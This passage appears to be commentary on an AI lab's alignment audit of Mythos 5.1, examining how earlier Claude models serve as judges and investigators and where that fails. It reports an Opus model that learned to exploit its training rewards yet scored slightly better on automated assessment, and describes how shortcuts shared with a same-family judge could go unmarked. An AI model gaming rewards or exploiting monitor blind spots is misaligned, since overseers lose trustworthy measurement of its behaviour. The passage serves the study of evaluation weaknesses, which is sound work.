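Earlier models increasingly do the testing themselves. In the audit of Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 was both the judge and an investigator, alongside a variant trained only to be helpful. Opus 4.8 looked for cheating in the training records. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* treats this as a fundamental weakness of the audit, since one AI questions another and a third grades the result, with Mythos 5 in two of the roles. The review adds that an Opus model that had learned to exploit its training rewards still passed Anthropic's automated assessment, with a slightly better overall score. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar concern about an earlier release, that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions.

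Some of this bias cancels out. If a Claude judge is slightly too lenient with all Claude models, the difference between two of them doesn't change. Anthropic measured such a bias in Mythos 5.1 by giving it the same transcripts with different stated authors. It was only 0.1 points out of 10 more lenient when told that the author was Claude. Blind spots distort the comparison more. If Mythos 5 treats a certain kind of shortcut as normal, it won't mark down either version for taking it, and a successor could take it far more often without any effect on its score.

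Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 a near-final draft of the alignment assessment to review, along with access to many internal discussions. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but pointed out omissions, including gaps in the list of the audit's blind spots. Anthropic broadly agreed with the review. This suggests that an older model can usefully critique a written report, but that is a different skill from noticing faults it shares with the model under test.

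Training data can also make the two versions more alike, and Mythos 5.1's included text written by other models. If a predecessor writes some of that text, the new version may inherit its traits, as a student model does from its teacher in distillation. If the same predecessor is also both the judge and the standard of comparison, an inherited fault may go unnoticed at every stage. The main protection is testing by people who use other methods and other models. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, not its own evaluations, caught the recent cybersecurity incidents and the sandbox case.
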